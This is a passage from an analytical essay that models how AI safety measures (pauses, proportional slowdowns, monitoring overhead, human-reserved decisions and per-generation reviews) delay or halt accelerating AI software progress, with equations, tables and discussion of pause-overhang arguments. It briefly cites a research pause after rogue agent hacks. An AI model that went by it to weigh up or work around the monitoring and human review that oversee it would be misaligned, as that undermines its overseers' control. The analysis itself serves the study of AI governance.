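The results so far assume that nothing outside the loop changes. But in the human-driven phase, companies hire more researchers and buy more chips every year, so progress depends on the date as well as on A, and the stretch result no longer applies.

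Let the research input R grow at a steady rate g_R, written with a subscript to keep it apart from the growth rate of software. A developer that permanently gives up a share τ of its inputs has (1 − τ)R(t), the amount that it would have had somewhat earlier without the cut. Setting (1 − τ)R(t) equal to R(t − lag) gives

lag = −ln(1 − τ)/g_R

If inputs triple every year, g_R is ln(3), or about 1.1 per year, and a 20 per cent cut leaves the developer 2.4 months behind. Software growth slows at first, then returns to its old rate, at which point the lag stops growing. This assumes the cut applies to both labour and compute. Cutting labour alone reduces R by less, and at α = 0.5 the lag is half as long.

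Annual tripling is roughly in line with recent growth. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. The company's internal forecast for 2027 implies growth of around 2.5 times a year, which would make the lag 2.9 months. If inputs doubled each year, it would be 3.9 months.

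ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same point without the equation. Each step up in capability requires multiplicatively more compute, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect. If inputs grow threefold a year, giving up half of them delays the laboratory by 7.6 months, and giving up 90 per cent delays it by a little over two years.

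A pause in research has a different effect. Suppose researchers stop for three months while the company keeps hiring and installing chips. When they resume, software is three months behind the baseline, but inputs are not. The company now has more researchers than the baseline had at the same software level, so they find the next improvements faster and the lag fades. The table compares this pause with a permanent 20 per cent cut in inputs, assuming λ = 0.6 and inputs that triple every year.

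| Time since the cost began | Lag from a permanent 20% cut | Lag from a three-month research pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 months | 3.0 months |
| 1 year | 1.1 months | 1.8 months |
| 2 years | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |
| 5 years | 2.3 months | 0.1 months |
| Long run | 2.4 months | none |

After about 16 months, the permanent cut sets progress back more than the pause does. But if hiring and chip purchases also stop during the pause, and then resume from where they were, the pause permanently delays progress by three months. The delay from the permanent cut, at 2.4 months, would then remain slightly shorter.

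A constant proportional cost is therefore more likely to outweigh a research pause during the human-driven phase, when AI does little to speed up research, than during a short explosion.

Growing inputs also shorten delays after AI takes over the research. If compute keeps tripling yearly and λ is 0.6, a 20 per cent slowdown delays a milestone twelve months away by 2.1 months instead of three, and a three-month pause in research delays it by 1.6 months. These figures hold for any feedback exponent, because the delayed and undelayed paths pass through the same software levels and benefit from the same growth in compute. With this growth, the lag from the 20 per cent slowdown levels off at 4.1 months even when r is below 1. The lags in the earlier table grow without limit only if outside inputs stay fixed.

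### Effects on the level and effects on growth

Economists know this pattern from the work that introduced the law of motion. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) built a model in which research drives growth, but the long-run growth rate depends only on factors economists usually take as given, such as population growth. Earlier models had implied that a permanent increase in the resources devoted to research would permanently raise an economy's growth rate. Jones (1995) observed in a companion article that the number of scientists and engineers had risen exponentially while growth rates had not. In his extended model, conventional government policies don't affect long-run growth.

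A permanent safety cost in the human-driven phase has the opposite effect of a research subsidy. Software growth slows temporarily, then returns to the rate it would have had without the cost, but the level of software stays a constant percentage lower. Hiring and chip purchases play the role that population growth plays in Jones's model.

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) finds the same separation in a model where fixed shares of savings and labour go to research. Those shares change levels and the transition, but not long-run growth. The economy need not settle down, because innovation can rise and fall in cycles if existing knowledge makes new discoveries hard enough and old knowledge becomes obsolete. The paper describes the parameter values behind its more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, not an estimate, so such cycles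 are a remote worry for AI.

Another objection is that a policy can change which kind of research gets done. In *The Long-Run Growth Effects of R&D Subsidies* (Segerstrom 1998), firms can either invent new products or improve existing ones, and subsidies do change long-run growth. For a wide range of parameters, a permanently higher subsidy lowers it. A safety rule that pushed researchers from one kind of AI research to another could likewise have lasting effects that the equation can't represent with a single R.

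Once AI does the research, a different condition determines whether a constant cost affects only levels or also long-run growth. With r exactly 1 and fixed outside inputs, software grows exponentially at rate g, and a constant cost permanently lowers that rate to mg, even though φ stays at 1.

With r below 1, growth slows over time, and the constant cost eventually leaves software at a fixed fraction of its baseline level, m^(1/(β − p)). For r = 0.6, p = 0.3 and m = 0.8, that fraction is about a third. The lag in months keeps growing even after the fraction settles, because software growth keeps slowing and a threefold improvement takes ever longer. A halt leaves no lasting percentage gap in this case, although software still reaches every later milestone D late.

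### Pauses that do not end where they began

A company that resumes research after a pause may have more chips and staff than when it stopped, or it may need weeks to get going again. *Cruxes for overhang* describes the resulting uncertainty with two simple models. In one, a pause sets capabilities back by the length of the pause. In the other, an underlying curve of progress continues during the pause, and laboratories catch up with it as soon as the pause ends. The post places the truth somewhere between the two.

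The law of motion also gives an intermediate answer, because software catches up only gradually. With the numbers used above, the gap halves roughly every year. But capability can catch up faster than software, because it also depends on how much compute goes into training. Suppose software and training compute normally contribute equally to progress, and only software stood still for three months. The lag in capability then shrinks to about a month and a half once the developer has trained a model on all the chips it now owns.

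A slow restart, by contrast, adds to the delay. If research speed climbs steadily from zero to normal over eight weeks, the company loses four weeks of progress on top of the pause. It may also lack some experience. *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a training run goes better if the company completed one a tenth of the size a year earlier, so it can't skip to the run it would have been ready for without the pause.

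These corrections are small for a pause of several weeks, such as the one described in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), but could be large after a pause of years. If inputs triple each year, they rise by about 10 per cent a month. With λ = 0.6, research would then be about 6 per cent faster when it resumed after a one-month pause.

### The overhang argument

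*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the concern using the example of a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities that then ends completely. Hardware improves during the ban, which creates unused capacity called an "overhang". As soon as the ban ends, developers can train models with far more compute than before, and capabilities rise very quickly, or even jump, until they return to the old trend.

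A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated the effects of a three-year pause. Better chips would let the same money buy 64 times as much compute, better algorithms would multiply effective compute by about another 64, and companies would be willing to spend eight times as much on a single run. Together, these factors would give the first big run after the pause more than 32,000 times the effective compute of the last one before it.

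*AI pause will likely backfire* warns that sudden progress gives developers less time to evaluate what an AI system is doing, work out how to improve it and intervene. Its author believes that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from fast takeoff scenarios. If so, a pause that ends in a jump could leave the world worse off than steady progress, even though it delays every milestone.

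*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* models capability as the sum of the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, with an explosive takeoff beginning once that sum crosses a threshold. If a pause has held back software, greater investment or hardware efficiency must make up the difference before takeoff can begin. At that point, more of the possible software gains remain unexploited than without the pause, and there is more hardware to run AI researchers who can find them.

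The author simulates this with faster early investment, expecting it to act in the same direction as a software pause. Tripling the pace of that investment raises the maximum speed of takeoff from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute per year. Almost all of that increase depends on the assumption that a cluster built for larger training runs can later run many more AI researchers. Without that assumption, the maximum speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. Several parameters are arbitrary, and the post warns that it may be wrong in important ways. It shows how a pause could backfire but provides little evidence about how likely that is.

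*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause would slow the growth of the inputs. It would reduce demand for chips, research and supporting infrastructure, so companies would invest less in all of them and fewer people would enter the field. Much of the missed work also has to happen in sequence, which limits how quickly anyone could catch up. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause delays it whatever happens afterwards. Overhang could take away more time than the pause adds only if laboratories worked through it in much less time than the gradual takeoff would have taken.

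The first part of this reply makes a large difference under the law of motion. With λ = 0.6, if inputs tripled every year during a three-year halt in software research, software would initially grow about seven times as fast after the halt as before it. If weaker demand meant that inputs grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, software would initially grow about twice as fast.

How far demand would fall depends on what the pause covers. Commenters on the post objected that chipmakers have other customers, and that demand for running existing models would continue. They argued that a pause on only the largest training runs would barely slow improvements in algorithms and hardware. One commenter thought about 90 per cent of the overhang problem would remain in that case. Such a pause would add little lasting delay and would end with a sharper jump than a pause on all AI research.

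There is little historical evidence for choosing between these views. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* concludes that there are none, and *Cruxes for overhang* doubts that a close historical analogue exists. But under the law of motion, no version of the argument puts software ahead of where it would have been on the same date without the delay. At most, the developer recovers the lost time by passing through the later levels faster. Whether that faster passage outweighs the delay depends on how much safety researchers learn from advanced models compared with existing ones, which the model does not include.

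### When the cost slows the growth of inputs

Cutting the share of inputs leaves a constant lag only if the remaining inputs grow as fast as before. Safety measures could also slow that growth, either by limiting how quickly companies may add compute or by reducing their revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. A developer that sells weaker models might expand more slowly every year, and its lag would keep growing.

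*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect the time horizon, a measure of AI capability developed by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The horizon at 50 per cent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute used for research and training also grew at a steady rate.

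In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Algorithms improve according to the same law of motion as before, except that experiment compute is the only input. AI labour doesn't enter the equation, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. After a period of adjustment, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute, and the growth rate of the horizon is then proportional to that of total compute.

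The authors tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in size, so comparing them isolates the effect of training compute. A straight line on logarithmic axes, with one slope for all models and benchmarks, explained about 91 per cent of the variation, or 95 per cent after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. This supports a power law, but they do not consider it decisive, because the data cover only two families and the trend shows some signs of levelling off.

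They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under the old trend, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2029, and with the projected slowdown it would do so in 2033. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the path to them falls in the slow period, so the lag keeps growing instead of settling at a fixed number of months.

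Two changes to the assumptions have opposite effects. If human researchers also contribute and staff growth stays the same, halving compute growth reduces the growth of the horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. If the benefit of extra training compute falls as models grow, the delays lengthen, and AI that completes week-long tasks with a 50 per cent success rate arrives seven years late instead of two.

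Compute growth may slow even without safety rules. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time needed to build a cluster. That would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. A forecast of the delay from a safety measure should start from this slower baseline, since the same proportional cut in inputs takes longer to make up when inputs are growing slowly.

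More recent progress casts doubt on the dates. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a case in which horizons double every three and a half months for two years and then return to the old trend. They would end up about ten times longer than that trend implied, equivalent to two extra years of progress, without compute costs having grown any faster. If compute growth no longer accounts for horizon growth as it did before 2025, the fixed ratio the forecast depends on has changed. Faster progress would also mean that more milestones are reached before the slowdown, which would shorten the delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculate.

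### Cost by regime

The table assumes that m is constant, and that outside inputs are fixed in the AI-driven phase and grow at rate g_R in the human-driven phase.

| Regime | Lag from a one-off delay D | Lag from a constant proportional cost | When the proportional cost is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven, r below 1 | D at every later milestone | T(1/m − 1), without limit | At every milestone where T exceeds D · m/(1 − m) |
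| AI-driven, r = 1 | D at every later milestone | T(1/m − 1), without limit; the growth rate falls from g to mg | At every milestone where T exceeds D · m/(1 − m) |
| AI-driven, r above 1 | D at every later milestone | T(1/m − 1), and never more than t*(1/m − 1) | Only if t*(1/m − 1) exceeds D, and then only at late milestones |
| Human-driven, inputs grow during the pause | D at first, fading towards zero | Rises towards −ln(1 − τ)/g_R | Eventually, for any D |
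| Human-driven, inputs stop during the pause | D for good | Rises towards −ln(1 − τ)/g_R | Eventually, if −ln(1 − τ)/g_R exceeds D |

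## Costs that change the growth exponent

A constant m stretches the trajectory because it slows research by the same percentage at every software level. For many safety measures, that percentage would vary. If each better model needs a more demanding review, or if only people may approve certain changes, research slows by a larger percentage at a company whose AI has improved a thousandfold than at one that is just starting. A slowdown that increases with the software level can turn accelerating growth into decelerating growth.

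### The elasticity test

The kind of growth depends on how many per cent faster software improves when it is 1 per cent better. This number is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, which equals φ in the power law. A safety cost changes the growth exponent only if it changes this elasticity.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth exponent by multiplying the elasticities along each feedback loop and adding the results. The direct loop, from existing software to the difficulty of the next discovery, has an elasticity of 1 − β, or 0.75 at β = 0.25. The loop through AI labour has an elasticity of 0.3, because software that is 1 per cent better supplies 1 per cent more AI labour, which adds 0.5 per cent to the research input and makes progress 0.3 per cent faster. The two sum to 1.05, and growth accelerates because the total is above 1.

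Now suppose the developer permanently assigns a fifth of its AI labour to safety. Research has 0.8dA of labour instead of dA, but 1 per cent better software still increases that labour by 1 per cent. Every link keeps its elasticity, so the total is still 1.05. A constant factor drops out because an elasticity compares progress before and after a small rise in A, and the factor is the same in both.

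If m varies with A, the elasticity becomes

φ + d ln m / d ln A

The second term is the percentage change in m when software improves by 1 per cent.

The same test works with other measures of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would accelerate by itself if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and raises effort by exactly 15 per cent. If safety work takes 20 per cent of the effort both before and after the company adopts the model, the remaining effort also grows by 15 per cent. If safety's share rises to 21 per cent, the remaining effort grows by only about 13.6 per cent, and progress no longer accelerates by itself.

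### Costs that rise with capability

The simplest rising cost is a power of the software level:

m = (A/A₀)^(−θ)

A₀ is the software level at which the cost begins, and θ measures how quickly it rises. Multiplying the law of motion by this m lowers the feedback exponent from φ to φ − θ. Acceleration ends once θ reaches φ − 1, which equals p(1 − 1/r), or 0.05 when p = 0.3 and r = 1.2. At that value, the cost slows research by a further 3.4 per cent with each doubling of software (a factor of 2^(−0.05)), which is enough to end acceleration.

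A rising safety cost has the same effect in the equation as a faster increase in the difficulty of finding ideas. It raises β to β + θ, which lowers the returns to research from p/β to p/(β + θ). Someone who saw only the growth of software couldn't tell whether the easy discoveries had run out or the safety reviews had become more demanding.

If safety work takes only labour, it has to take more of it. To lose 3.4 per cent of its speed, the developer must move a further 10.9 per cent of its remaining research labour to safety with each doubling. After ten doublings, safety work would occupy 69 per cent of cognitive labour. Labour for capabilities research would still have grown about 320-fold, because total AI labour would have grown a thousandfold. Acceleration can therefore end while the research workforce is still growing.

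A cost can end acceleration without causing a long delay. If the first doubling takes 30 days without the cost, as in the earlier tables, a cost that rises just fast enough to end acceleration makes every doubling take about 30.5 days. The table compares this rising cost with a constant 20 per cent slowdown at r = 1.2.

| Software doublings | Days without a cost | Lag from a constant 20% slowdown | Lag from a further 3.4% loss per doubling |
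|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 258 | 64 days | 47 days |
| 14 | 339 | 85 days | 89 days |
| 30 | 569 | 142 days | 346 days |

Over the first thousandfold improvement in software, the rising cost, which removes the singularity, delays the developer less than the constant cost, which leaves it in place. The delay from the rising cost becomes the longer of the two at about the fourteenth doubling, when software is some 16,000 times better than at the start. It then grows without limit, while the delay from the constant cost never exceeds 220 days.

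A cost can also rise without changing the long-run growth exponent. Suppose each doubling of software adds safety work to every research step, equal to a tenth of the step's original research time. After n doublings, m is 1/(1 + 0.1n). The first doubling cuts research speed by 9 per cent, but later ones cut it by a smaller percentage because the extra tenth is added to a larger total. At r = 1.2, growth slows for the first 19 doublings and then accelerates. At that turning point, research runs at about a third of the speed it would have without the added safety work.

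A cost that levels off can also have a long temporary effect. Suppose m falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as a company extends its monitoring to all its research, and then stays there. At r = 1.2, the growth rate takes almost twelve doublings of software to recover. Forethought estimates that software can improve by 20 to 53 doublings in total, so the recovery could take up much of the takeoff. The eventual growth exponent is therefore a poor measure of the effect of a cost that changes mainly in the first few doublings.

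A rising cost can also remove the singularity while growth keeps accelerating, for example by reducing Ȧ from A^1.05 to something proportional to A · log(A). Ord regards the range where this happens as narrow in continuous models, because a slightly different equation puts growth outside it.

### Work that only people may do

A developer could let AI do most of the research but reserve some of it for people, for example decisions about what to train and whether a result is safe to use. Let H be the amount of human research labour, which stays fixed, and h the share of the work that people keep. A simple way to combine human and AI labour is

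L = H^h · (dA)^(1−h)

Doubling the software now multiplies cognitive labour by 2^(1−h) instead of 2. The elasticity of the loop through AI labour falls from p to p(1 − h), so growth accelerates only if p(1 − h) is greater than β. Dividing by β gives

r(1 − h) > 1

Acceleration ends when the share of work reserved for people reaches 1 − 1/r. That share is 17 per cent at r = 1.2 and 72 per cent at r = 3.6, the top of the range that Davidson and Houlden give.

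The next table puts these thresholds beside the ones for rising costs, with p = 0.3 throughout.

| r | φ | Further loss of speed per doubling that ends acceleration | The same loss, as a share of remaining research labour | Share of work reserved for people that ends acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 3.4% | 10.9% | 17% |
| 2.4 | 1.175 | 11.4% | 33.3% | 58% |
| 3.6 | 1.217 | 13.9% | 39.4% | 72% |

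"Share" here means an elasticity. If h is 0.17, a 1 per cent increase in human labour raises total cognitive labour by 0.17 per cent. The value of h depends on which tasks people keep and how much the rest of the research relies on them, and hours are a poor measure of either. As AI labour grows, the human share of hours approaches zero even if h never changes. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday means that people supply 24 per cent of the workdays. If h were 0.24, it would be enough to prevent acceleration at r = 1.2, but the share of workdays is not an estimate of h. It would fall to 14 per cent if the number of agents doubled and people kept exactly the same tasks.

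Spending is a better guide to h because, as Cunningham and colleagues show, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity when a company minimises its costs. A company that spent 17 per cent of its budget for cognitive labour on people would have an h of about 0.17. The estimate is less reliable if a rule sets how many people the company employs, because its spending no longer reflects what it thinks they contribute.

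Better AI could also help people with the work they keep. A researcher who approves experiments may be able to review twice as many if each comes with a good summary. If the productivity of human work rises by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in software, the critical share at r = 1.2 doubles to 33 per cent. Requiring people to make certain decisions therefore slows the feedback less than also requiring them to do all the preparation.

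The formula 1 − 1/r assumes that plentiful AI labour can partly make up for scarce human labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. The formula assumes σ = 1, at which adding AI labour can always raise output a little more. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as when every experiment needs one signature and an hour of a person's time.

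In Tadepalli's model, σ is between 0 and 1, and any human-only share that stops shrinking eventually prevents acceleration, however small it is. With unlimited AI labour, total research capacity cannot exceed

H · h^(−1/(1−σ))

where h is now the share of tasks that only people may do. At Tadepalli's baseline of σ = 0.61, reserving a tenth of the tasks caps research capacity at about 370 times what the human staff could do alone. At p = 0.3, progress could then be at most about six times as fast as with people only. If each piece of research required human work in fixed proportion, the cap would be ten times the human staff's capacity, and progress would be only twice as fast.

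These ceilings allow a large temporary acceleration, especially when h is small. With a 1 per cent reservation and σ = 0.61, research capacity could rise more than 100,000-fold before people became the limit.

A developer could also keep handing tasks to AI, but more slowly. Under Tadepalli's baseline estimates, the human-only share of research falls by about 60 per cent each time cumulative research effort doubles. To prevent an explosion, it would have to fall by less than 24 per cent per doubling, so a rule would need to cut the pace of automation by about 71 per cent. A milder rule wouldn't change the long-run growth exponent, because efficiency gains already limit growth more tightly than automation does in the model.

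This is why Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI progress should focus on efficiency. At the baseline, lowering the returns to efficiency research by about 6 per cent is enough to rule out an explosion. A fixed monitoring overhead would not do this, because it makes every AI researcher more expensive by the same percentage without affecting how quickly later improvements make them cheaper. A safety cost lowers the returns only if it takes back more of the gain each time efficiency improves. The 6 per cent figure is also uncertain, and at the top of Tadepalli's 95 per cent interval the necessary reduction is about 60 per cent.

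People could instead keep control of one part of the technology. Ord mentions possible bans on certain approaches to recursive self-improvement, and a company might forbid AI to redesign the training objective while letting it speed up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues analyse a system with two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up, where AI improves only one of them. If each process uses half of the compute at the start, even reducing one process's compute use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. AI progress on the unrestricted part produces a growth spurt, which ends when the restricted part uses nearly all the remaining compute.

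### Cuts to experiment compute

In the calculations so far, a permanent cut in experiment compute left φ unchanged because R = L^α · C^(1−α) gives labour a constant elasticity of α. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that limits on compute or data may slow software progress. If labour and compute are poor substitutes, a cut in compute also weakens the feedback.

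A function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) can represent this:

R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here a is the initial weight of labour, and σ now measures how easily labour and experiment compute replace each other. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to ln L gives labour's elasticity:

a · L^ρ / [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · C^ρ]

When σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and with equal weights the elasticity simplifies to C/(L + C). In units where L and C both start at 1, the elasticity is initially 1/2. Halving compute lowers it to 0.5/1.5, or 1/3.

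At λ = 0.6, the cut lowers p from 0.3 to 0.2. With β = 0.25, this reduces r from 1.2 to 0.8, which ends acceleration. But doubling AI labour while compute stays fixed would lower p by the same amount without the cut, because 1/(2 + 1) is also 1/3. Growth of 40 per cent in AI labour would be enough to end acceleration, so the safety measure only brings that change forward.

A constant cut in compute still slows progress, and by more over time. Halving compute slows progress by 22 per cent at first and by 34 per cent once labour is abundant. Diverting half of the labour also slows progress by 22 per cent at first, but this effect shrinks towards zero as compute becomes the bottleneck. If σ were above 1, cutting compute would raise labour's elasticity instead. Existing estimates of σ are inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

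Limits on training compute are a separate problem. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. Capability then stops growing at a level proportional to the square of training compute, so a developer that halved its training compute would stop at a quarter of the level. They also suggest that algorithms may depend on scale because developers have had so much new compute to exploit. If so, researchers facing a limit might find algorithms that need less compute.

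### Money and hardware

AI progress as a whole may keep accelerating after software progress stops accelerating, because better AI can earn money to buy more chips and can help design and manufacture them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these connections as a network in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive.

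To apply their condition, list every stock that can accumulate, such as software, training compute and data. Then build a matrix M whose entries are

M_ij = d ln Ẋ_i / d ln X_j

Each entry of the matrix M is the percentage by which stock i accumulates faster when stock j is 1 per cent larger. Growth accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue of M is above 1. This eigenvalue is the factor by which M multiplies a set of percentage increases whose proportions it leaves unchanged. If software is the only stock, M has one entry, φ, and growth accelerates if φ > 1.

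A constant proportional cost in any sector leaves every entry unchanged, so it doesn't affect the condition. A cost matters if it changes how strongly one stock responds to another.

Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a sum of feedback channels. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in capability raises revenue by y per cent, the company spends a constant share of revenue on compute, and software and training compute contribute equally to capability. Leaving out data, and giving experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers an elasticity of 0.3 each, acceleration requires

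r + y + 0.6y/β > 1

With p = 0.3 and r = 0.8, β is 0.375 and software alone cannot sustain acceleration. But at y = 0.1 the sum is 1.06, so acceleration continues with the help of the economic loops. If restrictions on releasing advanced models halved y, the sum would fall to 0.93 and acceleration would end. These values of y are illustrative, since there is little direct evidence about its size.

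Several safety costs enter this condition:

- Release rules that bite harder on more capable models lower y. A rule that reduces the revenue from every model by the same percentage does not.
- An absolute cap on a company's compute breaks the link from revenue to chips. A cap on the percentage of compute that goes to capabilities research, such as Larsen and Dean's, leaves the link intact.
- Reserving research for people weakens the software loop, but the other loops can compensate. At r = 1.2 and y = 0.1, the critical human share rises from 17 to 41 per cent.

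Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for improvements in chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are the researchers' judgements. If they are right, a safety rule for software research could leave stronger feedback loops unaffected.

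Those loops are probably slower, because factories and data centres take time to build. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. A company worried about the next twelve months would learn more from studying the software loop alone.

### When progress has to outrun a loss

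A constant cost can decide the outcome if something continually erodes the stock that research builds up. Ord notes that small changes to the growth equation don't usually alter the kind of growth unless they make the rate of progress zero or negative somewhere along the path. Consider

Ȧ = m · k · A^φ − δA

where δ is the fraction of software's value that disappears in each period, perhaps because methods designed for old chips stop being useful. Software grows only if m · k · A^(φ−1) exceeds δ.

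Suppose research adds 10 per cent a month and losses remove 8.5 per cent. Software grows by 1.5 per cent a month, and if φ is above 1, growth accelerates. With m = 0.8, research adds only 8 per cent, so software shrinks by 0.5 per cent a month, and the weaker software slows research further. The constant safety cost therefore prevents a takeoff that it would only have slowed if there were no losses.

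The starting level matters a great deal when φ is close to 1. At φ = 1.05, a 20 per cent slowdown raises the software level needed for growth about 87-fold. But this exception is unlikely to matter for software that is already improving quickly, because δ would have to cancel nearly all the progress. A loss term is more plausible in the hardware loop, because chips wear out and become obsolete, whereas algorithms don't wear out and researchers rarely forget useful ones. In that loop, a constant cut in investment could determine whether the stock of compute grows or shrinks.

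### Would safety costs rise or fall?

Safety seems likely to take a growing share of research. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, including safety research, deliberation within companies and society's ability to respond. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Judgements about whether a new system is safe are often hard to check. If AI speeds up capabilities research a hundredfold and safety judgements only tenfold, a developer that wants the same assurance for each improvement must devote a larger share of its effort to safety or wait.

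The opposite argument is that AI will do the safety work too. If the necessary work grows in proportion to A^w while AI labour grows in proportion to A, safety's share of labour changes as A^(w−1), which falls if w is below 1. OpenAI expects its models to do most security work soon, which makes a falling share possible, but automation alone doesn't reduce the labour needed for safety relative to research. When the same software improvement makes both the monitor and the monitored model twice as efficient, the overhead stays the same percentage. It falls only if developers find ways to check more work with less effort.

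Falling safety costs cannot permanently raise the growth exponent, because m cannot rise above 1. As these costs fall, progress accelerates more than φ alone implies, but the extra acceleration fades once little of the cost remains. Rising costs have no such limit, because they can keep reducing research speed towards zero.

Monitoring overhead seems unlikely to rise fast enough to end acceleration by itself. If OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20 per cent applied only to AI labour, at r = 1.2 it would have to reach 35 per cent after one doubling of software and about 280 per cent after ten. If it also applied to all experiments, it would have to reach 27 per cent after one doubling and 114 per cent after ten. Automated investigations might add that much overhead if advanced models are much harder to understand, but a developer would have a strong incentive to find a more efficient method long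 before then.

Human review is a more plausible way for safety to change the growth exponent, because the supply of qualified people grows slowly and AI cannot relieve the shortage without taking over some of their judgement. A company under competitive pressure could gradually reduce the human role, letting AI first prepare decisions and then make the routine ones. The effect on growth would last only if the company or a regulator kept people in charge of that work after AI appeared able to do it.

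## Delays repeated for every model generation

If AI shortens the time between models, a fixed-length review of every new model takes up a growing share of research time. Suppose a developer stops capabilities research for 30 days to examine each new model. If building a model otherwise takes six months, the developer loses a seventh of its research time to reviews. If AI later cuts the building time to a week, it loses four-fifths.

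Let T be the generation time without the review and d the length of the review. If research stops during the review, the speed factor is

m = T/(T + d)

| Generation time without the review | m with a 14-day review | m with a 30-day review | m with a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 30 days | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 days | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Once developing a generation takes much less time than reviewing it, each generation takes about d, the length of the review, however fast the AI works. A fixed review in every generation prevents a singularity at any value of r, unlike a cost that rises as a power of the software level.

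### The singularity theorem

The law of motion doesn't divide progress into model generations, so it can't include a review of each one. Ord instead models progress in steps, and compares the feedback loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the microphone and loudspeaker are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. In AI research, each step can last months or years.

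Let T_n be the time the nth trip round the loop takes, and A_n the software level after it. Software stays at A_n until the next trip is complete. Ord's theorem is that software passes every finite level before a finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
- A_n eventually exceeds every finite level.

The proof has three cases. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so software is still finite on that date. If A_n never exceeds some level, software never passes that level, however many trips there are. If the sum is finite and A_n is unbounded, infinitely many trips finish by the date given by the sum, and together they take software past every level.

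Generation times have to approach zero quickly enough that their total stays finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner has to complete infinitely many stages in a finite time. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a month, and so on, approach zero too slowly, so their total grows without limit, while times of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a month, and so on, add up to about seven weeks.

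Large gains per trip cannot produce a singularity if the trips shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, each trip multiplies software by 2^A, and the nth trip takes 1/n units of time. Software grows extraordinarily fast but stays finite at every date. In another, the nth trip adds only 1/n to software but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time, slightly less than in the first example, and software reaches a singularity.

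Any lower limit on generation time, even one hour, rules out singular growth. If each generation takes at least T_min, at most t/T_min generations fit into a period of length t.

The theorem also explains why the costs have different effects. A one-off delay adds a finite amount to the sum, and a constant proportional cost multiplies the sum by 1/m, so the sum stays finite in either case. A review of fixed length d in every generation adds d infinitely many times, which makes the sum infinite.

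### A four-month first generation

Suppose the first generation takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 months and so on add up to eight months. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described the same pattern in 1985. In his version, the researchers are AIs running on the computers they improve, so each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes after four years.

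The table shows when each generation is finished under three safety costs: a single one-month delay at the start, a constant 20 per cent loss of speed, and a one-month review that stops research in every generation. All figures are in months.

| Generation | No safety cost | Single delay | 20% loss of speed | Review in every generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
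| 3 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| End date | 8 | 9 | 10 | none |

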